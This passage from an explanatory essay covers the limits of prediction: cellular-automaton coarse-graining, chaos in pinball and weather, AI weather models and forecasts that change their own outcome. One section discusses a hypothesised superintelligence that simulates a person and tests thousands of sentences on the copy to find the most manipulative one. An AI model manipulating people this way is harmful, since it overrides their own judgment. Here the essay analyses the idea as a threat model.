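In symbols, *C*(*f*ᴺ(*a*)) = *g*(*C*(*a*)), where *a* is the starting row, *f* is one step of the original rule, *g* is one step of the new rule and *C* is the summary. Mathematicians say that summarising and running *commute*. If the condition holds for one step of the new rule, it holds for any number of steps, so a forecaster can summarise the starting row, discard the details and still get the later summaries right.

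A computer can check a proposed summary in a finite number of cases. It takes every possible stretch of three neighbouring blocks, runs the original rule for *N* steps, and records what happens to the middle block. The proposal fails if two stretches have identical summaries at the start but their middle blocks have different summaries at the end, because the summary has then left out information that affects the result. If this never happens, the recorded results are the new rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement.

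Their clearest success was with rule 146, whose patterns look random. They grouped its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black.

We can check by hand why this works. Under rule 146, a cell is black after a step only if the three cells above it were 111, 100 or 001, where 1 means black. Neighbouring cells share two of those three cells, so three adjacent black cells can come only from 11111. A run of three or more black cells therefore comes only from a run two cells longer, and every long run loses one cell from each end at each step. We can work out by subtraction, without a simulation, that a run of 3,000 black cells will be 1,000 cells long after 1,000 steps.

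The discarded details still affect the fine pattern. Changing a few cells in a block that isn't solid black can produce differences that spread without limit, even though the summary stays exactly the same. Discarding such details is more useful than dropping ones that would have faded anyway, because it can turn a complicated process into a simple one.

The longer paper that followed, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), includes an example closer to society. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each black cell is a car, which moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and recording only the number of cars in each pair gives a new rule with three symbols, for zero, one and two cars. The new rule tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not the exact position of each car.

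Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes. They never found a simple rule that became complicated when coarse-grained.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's result for rule 110 is much less impressive than later accounts suggest. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If we mark blocks of five cells as 1 when they read 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every block is 0 after the first step. The blocks therefore follow rule 0, which turns every cell to 0. This correctly forecasts an irreducible system, but only by predicting that a sequence the system can't produce won't appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial. They also found summaries of rule 110 that keep more information, such as one that merges two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells and keeps the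 rest separate. These reduce the amount of data somewhat but leave the behaviour as complicated as before.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found better evidence in a different automaton that can also run any program. Each of its cells has 14 possible states, and when they summarised each pair of cells with one of four symbols, the new rule was that every symbol stays as it is. The summary captures three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest. The automaton's design left some outcomes unspecified, though, and they filled these in by leaving the cells unchanged, which made such a summary easier to find.

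### The 16 remaining rules

The 16 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these that swap left with right or black with white. They suspected that they had only run out of computing power. The number of ways to sort blocks into two non-empty groups grows from 65,534 for blocks of four cells to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven.

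They supported this suspicion with an experiment on thousands of randomly chosen rules, some with more than two colours. As the blocks grew, the share of rules with at least one block pattern they could never produce approached 100%. Any such rule has at least the trivial summary that rule 110 has.

But this approach fails for all 16 rules. Each rule has an outer neighbour, either the left or the right, that always flips the outcome when flipped. Under rule 30 it is the left one, as the table shows. To produce any given row, we can choose two adjacent cells of the row before it freely and then work out the others one by one, moving left. Every pattern therefore has a predecessor, so none is impossible. Any useful summary of these rules must be of some other kind.

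Later searches have not settled whether the 16 remaining rules can be coarse-grained. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the ratio of rules with a coarse-graining to rules without one rises strongly as the blocks get larger. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, devised a search that abandons a proposed summary as soon as part of it fails. On an ordinary laptop, it covered every possible reduction of one two-colour rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for any of the 16. They note that no one has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

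### Irreducible does not mean unpredictable

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that computational irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only by a standard that no real forecast has to meet. He considers several ways of making Wolfram's idea precise, and under each, an irreducible system could still be predictable by ordinary standards.

One way is to rely on Turing's result about the halting problem, which is also the basis for Moore's pinball machine. That result rules out a single method that works for all cases, but it allows a collection of methods that each work for a large group of cases. Scientists rarely need more than such a collection.

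A process can also be defined as irreducible if no other method's running time grows more slowly as the task gets longer. This comparison reliably shows which method is faster only for very long tasks. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a wasteful version of the program that doubles the bacteria count each generation. The wasteful version's running time grows far more slowly than that of the program that counts the bacteria one by one, but the one-by-one program is faster for the first several generations.

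A third approach treats prediction as an NP-hard problem, one of a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries for 100 towns, but that is the time needed to try every route. Good software routinely finds the exact answer for 100 towns, and when it can't, a slightly longer route is usually good enough.

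His conclusion is that prediction comes in degrees, and a forecast can be useful without being exact, certain or valid forever. This seems right, but it shows only that irreducibility doesn't rule out useful predictions, not that one exists in any given case. He goes too far when he writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view however we define it, because rule 110's summaries with many symbols are as complicated as the original. Sornette (2025) makes a similar overstatement in *Mastering Uncertainty* when he calls Wolfram's message "misleading" and says that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. That is a fair description of air, but nobody knows whether such variables exist for the 16 unreduced rules.

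### Wolfram's limit on what AI can do

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", where useful summaries exist, and that science succeeds by working inside them. He thinks AI can help find new pockets but cannot solve all of science, because an AI must compute too. His Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture, states that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If this is true, no intelligence can systematically work out their results with less computation, and some questions will always fall outside the pockets.

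He illustrates this with small neural networks. One had about 800,000 adjustable numbers and was trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a pattern, it usually continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. Another network predicted how three bodies would move under one another's gravity fairly well when the paths were simple, but did worse as they became more complicated.

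Wolfram treats the second failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. This evidence is weak, because a small network can easily miss a shortcut that a larger one, or a mathematician, would find. His general argument depends on his principle rather than on these tests, but no one has proved that principle for the physical world.

Even if he is right, irreducibility would rule out a formula that made simulation unnecessary, but a fast enough computer could still predict the process by simulating it. If an irreducible process takes one step a day, a computer that carries out a billion steps a second can predict it years ahead by running every step. If society were irreducible, a computer as fast as the one made of atomic nuclei might still simulate it faster than real time, provided it had the right rules and starting data.

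### Why crowds are not gases

The best-known proposal for such a formula is psychohistory, a fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which he began publishing in 1942. The mathematician Hari Seldon uses it to predict the fall of a galactic empire centuries ahead. Asimov, a chemist by training, modelled psychohistory on the behaviour of gases. Seldon can predict the actions of a large enough population but not of one person, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas but not the path of one molecule.

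The analogy holds if people choose independently. Suppose a million people each choose between two options with equal probability. The share choosing the first option would typically deviate from one half by about √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000,000), or 0.05 percentage points. In a population of a hundred million, the deviation would be about 0.005 percentage points.

Now suppose there is a correlation of ρ between the choices of any two people. The variance of the share, which is the square of its typical deviation, becomes

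0.25 × [1/*N* + ρ(1 − 1/*N*)].

As the population *N* grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second approaches ρ. If ρ is 0.01, the typical deviation levels off at about √(0.25 × 0.01), or 5 percentage points, so a million people correlated in this way are no easier to predict than 100 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.01 means that two people chosen at random make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. A single piece of news could produce this correlation if it either raised everyone's probability of choosing the first option to 55% or lowered it to 45%, with equal chances. A researcher who studied people in pairs would hardly notice the effect, but it makes the total a hundred times harder to predict.

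Molecules influence one another too, but in an ordinary gas the influence fades over very short distances. If people influenced only their neighbours, averages would still be easier to predict in large populations. A million people split into groups of 100, with everyone in a group always making the same choice, would act like 10,000 independent people. The typical deviation would be 0.5 percentage points, and a larger population would reduce it further. Prices, laws and national news are different because they reach almost everyone at once.

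People are also not interchangeable the way oxygen molecules are. Swapping a president with a baker could change a great deal. Asimov used this weakness in his plot, in which a mutant who can control other people's emotions conquers much of the galaxy and upsets Seldon's predictions.

A crowd can still be predictable when its members share influences. In the example with the news, a forecaster who learned which way the news would go could again predict the share to within about 0.05 points. A superintelligence might do much better than a human forecaster by finding the shared influences and measuring them early. But it would have to forecast those influences as well, and some of them, such as a leader's decision or a sudden death, are single events, so averaging over many people doesn't make them easier to predict.

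### Short laws still need facts about the Earth

A universe that follows a few short laws can contain things that have no short description. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Complexity and Intelligence*, using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a pattern by the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure, the Earth is far more complex than the universe that contains it.

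A part can be more complex than the whole. For example, a one-line program can print every ten-digit number in order, but a program that prints one particular number, chosen at random, must also identify which one. This usually takes about 33 more bits, because there are 10¹⁰ possibilities. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggests that a program for the whole universe might need only the laws of physics, perhaps 500 bits. A program for the Earth alone would also have to specify where and when to look.

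The length of that address depends on the physics. If the laws and a simple starting state allowed only one history, the address could be short. With Lloyd's figures for the size and age of the universe, about 320 bits would single out any cubic metre at any second. But Yudkowsky assumes that every quantum possibility happens in some branch of the universe. The program must then pick out our branch, and every chance event that shaped the Earth makes the address longer. He estimates that this would take about as much information as listing the positions of all the Earth's atoms. The same problem arises if there is only one branch and quantum events are truly random.

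Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. Even if 820 bits were enough to describe the Earth, the program would have to simulate the history of the universe exactly to print that description, and Lloyd's limits rule this out.

A forecaster of human society has the same two needs on a smaller scale. Even a complete and short theory of human behaviour would not contain who is in power, what each bank owes or which families plan to move. Somebody would have to collect those facts.

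### Can a machine learn compact rules from data?

People found the laws of planets and gases over centuries. A superintelligence might find rules for society by training on records of it, but accurate predictions would not prove that it had found them. For example, Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits before Newton explained those shapes. Newton's law, that two masses attract each other with a force of *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², also applies to moons, tides and cannonballs.

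Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI model trained on orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and it learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers then gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets, and examined the forces it predicted for the remaining cases. If the model had learned Newton's law, those forces should have obeyed it. Instead, the formula they found to match its predictions was a nonsensical law of force.

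*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a model about as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after training on up to 20 billion tokens, or small units of data. The result shows that a model can forecast well without having the compact rule that generates the data. It does not show that larger models or other training methods would fail, since these models are small by current standards. A social forecasting model with the same flaw could do well in ordinary years and fail when a war or a new law changes the conditions. Vafa and colleagues found that models that filled in gaps in ways closer to the true rules also did better on new tasks that depended on those rules.

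In his 2024 Nobel lecture, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, conjectured that a learning algorithm running on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasons that natural things have survived some process of selection, such as evolution for living things or erosion for mountains, which gives them a structure that an algorithm can learn. His main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A typical protein could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check, but AlphaFold usually predicts the right one without simulating the folding.

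Wolfram also thinks neural networks have found previously unknown regularities in proteins, though he notes that they often do less well on complicated structures. The two disagree mainly about how much of nature lies in pockets of computational reducibility. The conjecture is hard to test, because if no algorithm managed to learn a process, its defenders could say the process contained no pattern.

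It is also unclear how far Hassabis's reasoning extends to society. Markets, languages and legal systems have survived a kind of selection too, so they may well have structure that an algorithm could learn. But AlphaFold trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, whereas a machine could study the fall of only a few dozen large empires. Many of those empires traded with, fought or copied one another, so they are not independent cases.

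## Pinball and weather: how small errors limit foresight

Even with exact laws and a fast enough computer, a forecaster must still measure the starting state. In a chaotic system, any error in that measurement grows exponentially, so even a large improvement in precision extends the forecast only a little.

### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) reduces the game to a ball that moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, with gaps *L* of 5 centimetres between disks. Two such balls can travel on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

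1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different ways. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*.
2. Tilting a mirror turns the reflected light by twice the tilt, and the same goes for a bouncing ball. The two paths therefore separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*.

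Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. A computer with exact data could trace the path easily, so the obstacle is the initial error rather than computational irreducibility.

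The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a starting error ε grows as ε*e*^(λ*t*), it reaches the largest error we can tolerate, δ, at the time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

This is the prediction horizon, which *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) states with an extra constant. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. For the pinball, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce, and a tolerance of 2 centimetres gives a horizon of 11.9 bounces. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces (ln(1,000)/1.61).

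Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but it doesn't prevent aiming such a heavy ball more finely than an atom's width, as Heninger argues it does. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second could reach the first disk with an error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would give a horizon of about 22 bounces. The vibrating atoms of the disks are a better reason to set the limit at 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Heninger's mistake hardly affects his conclusion, though, since making the aiming error ten million times smaller doesn't even double the horizon.

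### Lorenz's argument about the weather

In the pinball formula, better measurement always lets us predict further ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this might not be true of the atmosphere. Air moves in patterns of every size, from gusts to storms as wide as a continent, and the small patterns change fastest. An error about a gust soon becomes an error about a thundercloud, and later about a storm. Measuring still smaller swirls adds an earlier step to this chain, but each added step is shorter than the one after it.

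Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the last step takes 7 days and each earlier step takes half as long as the next. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days. With these numbers, even a forecaster who measured every gust on Earth couldn't predict the weather more than 14 days ahead.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to a different source, a 1966 report in which Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his own model left out processes important for estimating the limit. Newer simulations give slightly longer horizons. One study found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, and others put the limit at 17 days outside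 the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

### AI weather models and the two-week limit

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, then apply this repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, note that such models have beaten the best physics-based ones at forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. This surprised many experts. According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, one earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would need 10³⁰ years of records. The models still struggle with extremes unlike anything in their training data.

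Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test whether any starting state could give a good forecast beyond two weeks. For each of 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a computer ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted those numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. At ten days, the adjusted starting states cut the error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim then fitted 61 of the starting states to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days.

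Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method needs to know the outcome. Chaos even makes this kind of fitting easier, because tiny changes to the start lead to many different futures, and the search can pick one close to what happened. The adjusted starts cut the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in a second model, Pangu-Weather, so some of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Some of it probably corrected real errors in the data, since on average it strengthened a tropical circulation that the data seem to understate, judging by weather balloon measurements. But fits longer than two weeks needed such fine adjustments that rounding in ordinary seven-digit arithmetic erased them, and no network of weather instruments is that precise.

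AI models may be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's argument, because they lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which it depends. Chen and colleagues compared 50 forecasts from each of four recent AI models, all starting from the weather of 26 June 2021. Errors spread to larger scales over the following days, as expected, but the smallest errors did not show the fast early growth seen in physics-based simulations.

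Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to coarse-graining, since the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid error growth, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than models trained on the slow variables alone at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days in the version that steps forward 24 hours at a time, but for only 2.0 days in the one-hour version, where small errors grew faster. Part of that drop may occur simply because the one-hour version runs 24 times as often and can add new errors at each step.

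A model that learns only the average effect of gusts can thus forecast storms better than one built to track each gust. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to predict society without simulating every person, but it doesn't settle how predictable the real atmosphere is. Vonich and Hakim suspect that small errors barely affect large-scale weather, in which case the AI models are missing nothing important. Physics-based simulations suggest the opposite, and only forecasts made in advance could show which is right.

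### What remains predictable past the horizon

In October 2026, *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) described an AI model said to challenge "50 years of chaos theory". The same month, *Weather Forecast Accuracy Doubled by Microsoft PBC* (Voss, 2026) reported that a Microsoft method called Probabilistic Bias Correction had doubled accuracy at two to six weeks and outperformed 34 international teams. Better probabilities at that range are valuable, but they don't contradict Lorenz, whose limit concerns the weather on a particular day.

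Forecasting centres produce probabilities by running a model many times from slightly different starts. If 35 of 50 runs bring rain to Paris on Saturday, the chance of rain is about 70%. Further ahead, the runs spread out until they differ from one another as much as Saturdays picked at random from past years. From then on, historical records predict the weather as well as the model does, or better. Forecasters can still expect July in Paris to be warmer than January, and slow influences such as ocean temperatures can shift the odds for weeks or months.

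Forecasts of averages and probabilities can fail too, and drift is not the only cause. Heninger and Johnson also describe *multistable* chaos, in which a system can settle into one of several lasting patterns depending on how it starts. A forecaster with records of only one pattern will give the wrong odds after a switch to another. The switch may sometimes be predictable. Voss reports that an AI model predicted a tipping point in a simulated climate more than two years ahead, with an error of 11 days. However, a simulation supplies much better data than the real climate does.

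### Does chaos put a ceiling on superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits how good a superintelligence can become at some skills. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same investigation, illustrates this with three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Machines are far better than people at chess. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead among the disks. Extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains wherever success depends on predicting chaotic motion.

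*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) takes the argument much further, concluding that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. In its example, a number changes every second from *x* to *x*² − 1.9. Measuring the starting number a million times more accurately made the sequence predictable for 74 seconds instead of 49.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the 49-second figure is already based on a measurement accurate to an atom's width. People usually start with much rougher data, so they have more to gain from better measurements. In Heninger's game, someone who knows the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, and atomic precision would raise that limit to 12.

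In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't show humans are anywhere near them. He is answering Neil Lawrence and Monica Anderson, who argue that, beyond some point, more intelligence helps little because an unpredictable world requires exponentially more resources to weigh all the possibilities.

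According to research on professions, weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts tend to do badly, and poor feedback may explain this just as well as chaos does. A superintelligence would get the same slow and ambiguous feedback about society, though it could study many more past cases than any analyst.

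People have farmed, sailed and built cities despite chaos by finding the parts of the world that were regular enough to rely on, so chaos doesn't make planning useless. It would keep a superintelligence close to human level only if people had already found most of the useful regularity, and nobody has shown that they have. The AI weather models are evidence that they haven't, because the models produced better forecasts from records that meteorologists already had.

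Heninger and Johnson don't claim that superintelligence would be only marginally better than people, which is the claim these replies refute. AI Impacts also doubts that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence, because many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

### Chaos in neurons and brains

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which is strongest for small groups of neurons:

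- In connected neurons from guinea pigs, errors doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate an error would double at least 100 times in a second, growing by a factor of 10³⁰ if nothing stopped it.
- The retina responds regularly to a light that flashes fewer than 9 times a second. Above 9 flashes the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic.
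- Neurons in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells normally fire chaotically, but their firing becomes regular when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

The evidence for chaos in whole brains is mixed. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or random noise.

If chaos amplified atomic errors all the way up to behaviour, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original's chaotic activity within about a second. But atomic errors might never affect thoughts if, for example, the firing of neurons averaged out the random motion of their molecules. AI Impacts concedes that nobody has established whether the errors spread that far or how much of normal brain activity is chaotic. It also accepts that some behaviour is predictable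 long in advance. A woman asked for her name will almost certainly give it, whatever the exact timing of her neurons' firing.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos could make people harder to manipulate. A superintelligence might simulate a particular person, try thousands of sentences on the copy and use whichever worked best. This would fail if the person's reaction depended on chaotic activity in the brain. A commenter on LessWrong objected that people already manipulate one another easily. A con artist can exploit lonely people's desire for attention without predicting which of their neurons will fire. AI Impacts proposed checking how well human brainwashing works, but had not done so when it published the argument.

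### Steering without predicting

Heninger writes that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. A reviewer in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted his mathematics but rejected this inference. The reviewer quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball. Heninger himself notes that professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic disks by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it there.

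Frequent corrections can also control chaotic motion. Suppose a player could nudge the ball between bounces and place it to within a millimetre. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next bounce, and another nudge would bring it back to one. The ball could then follow a chosen path indefinitely without anyone predicting more than a bounce or so ahead. Some systems can be controlled without measurement. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

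AI Impacts points out that steering a chaotic system requires corrections that act on whatever the chaos amplifies and arrive before the errors have grown too large. For a chaotic brain, this could mean more than one correction a second at precise points inside the skull, which no conversation could provide. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson added that this kind of influence would fade when contact ended, so a nature retreat might be enough to end it.

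Heninger and Johnson have therefore established that some exact predictions are beyond any intelligence, although their critics have shown that a capable agent can often succeed without them. The effect on predictions about society depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow, and nobody has a reliable value of it for a society. AI Impacts considers traffic one of the clearest examples of chaos among groups of people. It is more sceptical about reported chaos in financial markets, because traders who found a pattern in prices would probably trade on it until it disappeared.

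## A published election forecast: predicting from inside the system

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change what it predicts. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) uses a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. A forecast can also make itself true. If depositors read that a bank is about to fail, they may all withdraw their money at once and cause the failure.

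*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. Correcting the forecast for people's reaction doesn't obviously help, because they will then react to the corrected forecast. The forecaster seems to face an endless chain of corrections.

### When a published forecast comes true

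Two papers from 1954 showed that the chain need not be a problem. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections in which some voters join the expected winner and others rally to the underdog.

Suppose a candidate will get 48% of the vote if voters expect a tie, and each extra point in a published forecast wins her another fifth of a point. If the forecast is *p*, her share is

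*R*(*p*) = 0.48 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5).

A forecaster who publishes 48% will be wrong, because the forecast discourages some voters and the candidate gets 47.6%. But a forecast of 47.5% will be correct. We can find this number by setting *R*(*p*) equal to *p*, which gives 0.8*p* = 0.38, so *p* = 0.475.

Some forecast will match the result even after it is published, provided the reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A vote share can't be below 0 or above 1, so the curve of results starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several numbers, such as the shares of five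 parties, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

In the example, the forecaster could also find the answer by repeated correction, since 48% leads to 47.6%, then 47.52%, and so on towards 47.5%. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani pointed out that their theorem doesn't depend on repeated correction reaching the answer. If many voters favour the underdog, the share for forecasts near 50% might be 0.48 − 1.5(*p* − 0.5). A forecast of 49.2% would then come true, but repeated correction gives 48%, 51%, 46.5% and 53.25%, each further from it than the last.

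### When no published number is right

Now suppose the candidate's supporters turn out in force only when a forecast shows her losing, so she gets 52% if *p* is below 0.5 and 48% otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, because the curve of results jumps across the diagonal at 50% without touching it. Any forecast that predicts a winner also picks the wrong one. For example, she wins with 52% after a forecast of 48%, and loses with 48% after a forecast of 52%.

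The economist Steven Durlauf, in Times Higher Education's *Taking it to the limits* (1998), defended Simon's proof against the cosmologist John Barrow, who had rejected it in a book. Durlauf argued that Simon wanted to show only that it is logically possible for a published forecast to be accurate. Barrow replied that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A voter picks one candidate or another and cannot cast 0.475 of a vote.

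Barrow is right about the mathematics, but indivisible votes need not cause a large error. If a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, the vote share moves in steps of one vote, and some forecast is right to within one vote. Large errors occur when many people switch at the same forecast, as the supporters in the second example do at 50%.

Making the reaction technically continuous wouldn't help much there. Suppose the share falls steadily from 52% to 48% as the forecast rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. A forecast of exactly 50% now comes true, but one of 50.05% produces a share of 49%. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's 1995 view that continuous reactions are so socially unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies.

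The forecaster must also know in advance how voters will react. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the reacting voters in the first example believe it, the 0.2 becomes 0.1. A forecast of 47.5% then leads to a result of 47.75%, and the right number to publish is about 47.8%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identifies a further difficulty when the outcome is uncertain. Unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

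The 1954 results nevertheless shaped economics. John Muth built on them in 1961 when he developed the theory of rational expectations, which concerns beliefs that remain correct once people act on them. Modigliani and Simon both thought poorly of that theory. Their own theorems had shown only that self-consistent forecasts can exist, not that people or forecasters will find them.

### A question that no device can answer correctly

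Wolpert, who later proved the theorem about computers that simulate themselves, found a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on human psychology. In the simplest version, we ask a device that can answer only yes or no, "Will you answer no?" A yes is wrong because the device didn't answer no, and a no is wrong because it did.

Wolpert (2017) turns this into a question about the physical world in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. Suppose the universe is deterministic and the device will answer at 11 a.m.

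1. List every possible state of the universe at 11 in which the device is answering yes.
2. Work out what each of these states will have become by noon.
3. Ask the device beforehand whether the universe at noon will be outside this set of states.

The universe will be outside the set exactly when the device answers no, so either answer is wrong. In Wolpert's notation, an *inference device* is a pair of functions of the universe's whole history. *X* gives the device's setup, including the question, and *Y* gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. A correct answer to the question above would require *Y* = −*Y*, which neither value satisfies.

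The result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum effects, and it holds even for a device with unlimited computing power. It also holds if someone loads the correct answer into the device beforehand, because the device must still give an answer of its own. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, Wolpert notes that the "computer" may include human beings, so the limit applies to people too.

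A second theorem by Wolpert shows that two devices can't each be guaranteed to predict the other if we can set them up independently. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they can't both be right.

These theorems show that for every device there is some question it can't reliably answer, but *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) also proves that for every single question there is some device that can. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant, because we usually care about particular questions and not all possible ones. A machine could in principle predict every election for a century and still fail on a trick question about its own answer. The second theorem is of more practical interest, since rival governments or trading firms might each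 have a superintelligence trying to predict the other's. It rules out a guarantee that both will succeed, but doesn't establish how often either would fail.

### Models that change their own data

Most machine learning assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the data used to judge it. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption and called the resulting problem *performative prediction*. They describe the effect with a *distribution map*, which assigns to each model the data that would result from using it.

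Hardt and Mendler-Dünner then distinguish two ways a model can be good. A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would do better on the data its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would do better when we judge each model on the data its own use would produce. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model generates never give a reason to replace it, even if a different model would have made the world more predictable.

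Companies deal with changing data by repeatedly retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. For a forecast of one number, scored by squared error, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by the strength of the reaction. In the first election example the strength is 0.2, so each retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance. In the underdog example it is 1.5, so each retraining increases the distance by half, even though a stable forecast exists.

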